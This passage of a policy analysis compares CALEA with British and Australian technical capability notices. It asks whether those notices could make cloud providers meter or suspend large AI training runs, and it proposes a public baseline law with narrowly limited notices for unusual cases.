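The number of requests rose in later years. The reports leave out the intelligence agencies, so they are incomplete evidence of how often the government sought help.

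The figures don't show whether companies cooperated because they knew the government could compel them, as supporters could argue, or whether voluntary help was enough and the compulsory powers were unnecessary, as opponents could argue. They do suggest that a government can regularly need a company's help without often needing it to build something new.

### Notices compared with CALEA

| Question | CALEA | British notice | Australian notice |
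|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is it? | One list of functions for all carriers | Can name a service, a function and a deadline | Can name a particular act or capability |
| How fast is it? | Years for standards and deadlines | Depends on consultation, review and construction | Usually at least 28 days of consultation, then construction |
| Who can scrutinize it? | Anyone can read the rules and challenge the standard | A judge reviews it in secret | Ministers approve it, and annual reports give totals |
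| Do competitors have the same duty? | Mostly | Only if they also get a notice | Only if they also get a notice |
| Who pays? | Depends mainly on the equipment's age | The government pays at least part | Usually the government |
| Does it reach companies abroad? | Mainly covers American networks | Yes, but courts can't enforce every kind of notice abroad | Yes, if they serve users in Australia |

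Notices are better suited to unusual technology than a general statute like CALEA. CALEA's drafters had to choose wording that applied to every switch, which led to years of argument over terms like "origin." Officials who consult one company can ask its engineers what the equipment does and write the order to fit it.

A notice is fast mainly when the power already exists and the company cooperates. British ministers could use the power only after Parliament had passed a general law and approved the list of duties, and section 253 didn't fully take effect until March 2018, more than a year after the Act passed. A company that objects can cause further delay by requesting a review and filing a lawsuit.

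The power to enforce notices abroad is useful for governments with few large technology companies of their own. The British government can ask a court to enforce some notices against companies overseas, including those about interception and communications data. Australia gives a company a defense if complying in a foreign country would break that country's law. But enforcing a notice against a company backed by a powerful government can lead to a diplomatic dispute, as it did with Apple.

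### Three clouds and one meter

Suppose a government wants three large cloud companies to meter training runs and can already require this by notice. If consultation takes six months, each company uses the full 180-day review, and construction takes a year, the meters will be running after about two years. If the government first had to spend two years passing a general law, and construction then took a year, the meters would be running after three years.

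However, separate negotiations with three companies could easily produce three different ways of measuring compute. One company might count its chips' peak capacity, another their measured operations, and the third only chip-hours. The regulator then couldn't reliably add up the compute used in a run split among the three companies. In Britain, the minister can partly address this by permitting companies with notices to discuss them with each other, and by developing a shared system for them to use. The government would then be writing an industry standard, but without the public criticism that exposed problems in the J-Standard.

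The government also could not give a notice to a fourth cloud provider until it knew the company mattered, even if the company already had the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A general law with a capacity threshold would cover that company automatically, and the three large providers couldn't complain that they were bearing a burden their competitor avoided.

The one benefit of secrecy is that a developer trying to hide a run wouldn't know which clouds had meters, so it couldn't simply choose one without a meter. But a meter can't deter people from breaking the rules if nobody knows it exists. A secret meter would be especially awkward for a cloud that promised its customers confidentiality. A public law is clearly better for a permanent duty on three of the best-known companies in the industry.

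### Whether either law already reaches compute

A cloud provider that rents out GPUs probably counts as a telecommunications operator under British law. The definition includes services for creating, managing or storing communications sent over a network, and "communication" includes data of any description. The training data a customer uploads fits this definition well, but it is less clear that the computation performed on that data does.

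A British notice could arguably require a cloud provider to be able to report how many chip-hours a named customer has used. Communications data includes data about a customer's use of the service, and the 2018 regulations let the minister make a company install government-supplied equipment for collecting it. But the purpose of a capability notice must be to prepare a company to help with a warrant or other authorization under the Act. Constantly metering every customer for an AI regulator would go well beyond that purpose, and no duty on the approved list covers stopping a customer's job.

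The exemption for companies serving 10,000 people or fewer makes sense for a small messaging service, but it could exempt compute providers that a cluster-size threshold would cover. A specialist GPU cloud might have only a few hundred customers and still host some of the largest training runs.

Britain also has national security notices, which can require a company to take almost any step the minister considers proportionate and necessary for national security. Such a notice could perhaps require a meter or even a halt. It would need a commissioner's approval, could go only to companies in Britain, and couldn't be used to avoid the need for a warrant. The code's typical examples are much more modest, such as routing an intelligence agency's communications more securely. A minister who used this power to set up compute regulation would be stretching it much as the FCC stretched CALEA.

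Australian law reaches the companies more easily, because it covers providers of electronic services with even one user in Australia. But a capability notice must help the domestic intelligence agency or a law enforcement agency protect national security or enforce laws against serious crimes, generally those punishable by at least three years in prison. A notice could support an investigation of a dangerous training run, but it doesn't suit a civil regulator that wants to check every large customer. Both countries would therefore probably need new legislation for routine metering.

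### A public baseline with notices for unusual cases

A mixed scheme would put the ordinary duties in a public law. Every compute provider above a minimum size would have to verify its large customers, measure their usage by a standard method and be able to suspend their accounts. The regulator could then give a notice to a company for which the standard method didn't work, perhaps because the company used unusual chips or linked many small sites into one cluster.

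The main danger is that officials would start to prefer notices to public rules, because a secret order requires agreement from far fewer people than a rule that needs consultation, evidence and votes. Notices could gradually replace the law they were supposed to supplement, especially if companies feared that refusing would harm their other dealings with the government.

The law could reduce this danger by letting notices change how a provider performs a listed function but not add functions. For instance, a notice requiring access to model weights would be invalid if the law provided only for metering. An independent judge should approve each notice after hearing from the company, and notices should expire after two years, as they do in Britain. If the regulator gave similar notices to several companies, it should have to propose a public rule instead.

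Notices should also be public by default. The government could withhold technical details that would help someone evade a meter, but it should reveal that the notice exists, which function it concerns and how many customers it affects. The separate order to use the capability should impose any secrecy about a named customer.

Notices are useful for a company that has no reason to ask for a different duty, such as a developer whose cluster technically passes the standard test but whose meter misses much of its training. The government would have to identify the gap and prove it to a judge, which is a reasonable condition for giving one company a duty that its competitors don't have. A cooperative company with unusual equipment wouldn't need a notice if the regulator published the standard duty and let companies apply to meet it another way, much as CALEA lets carriers use methods other than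 the industry standard.
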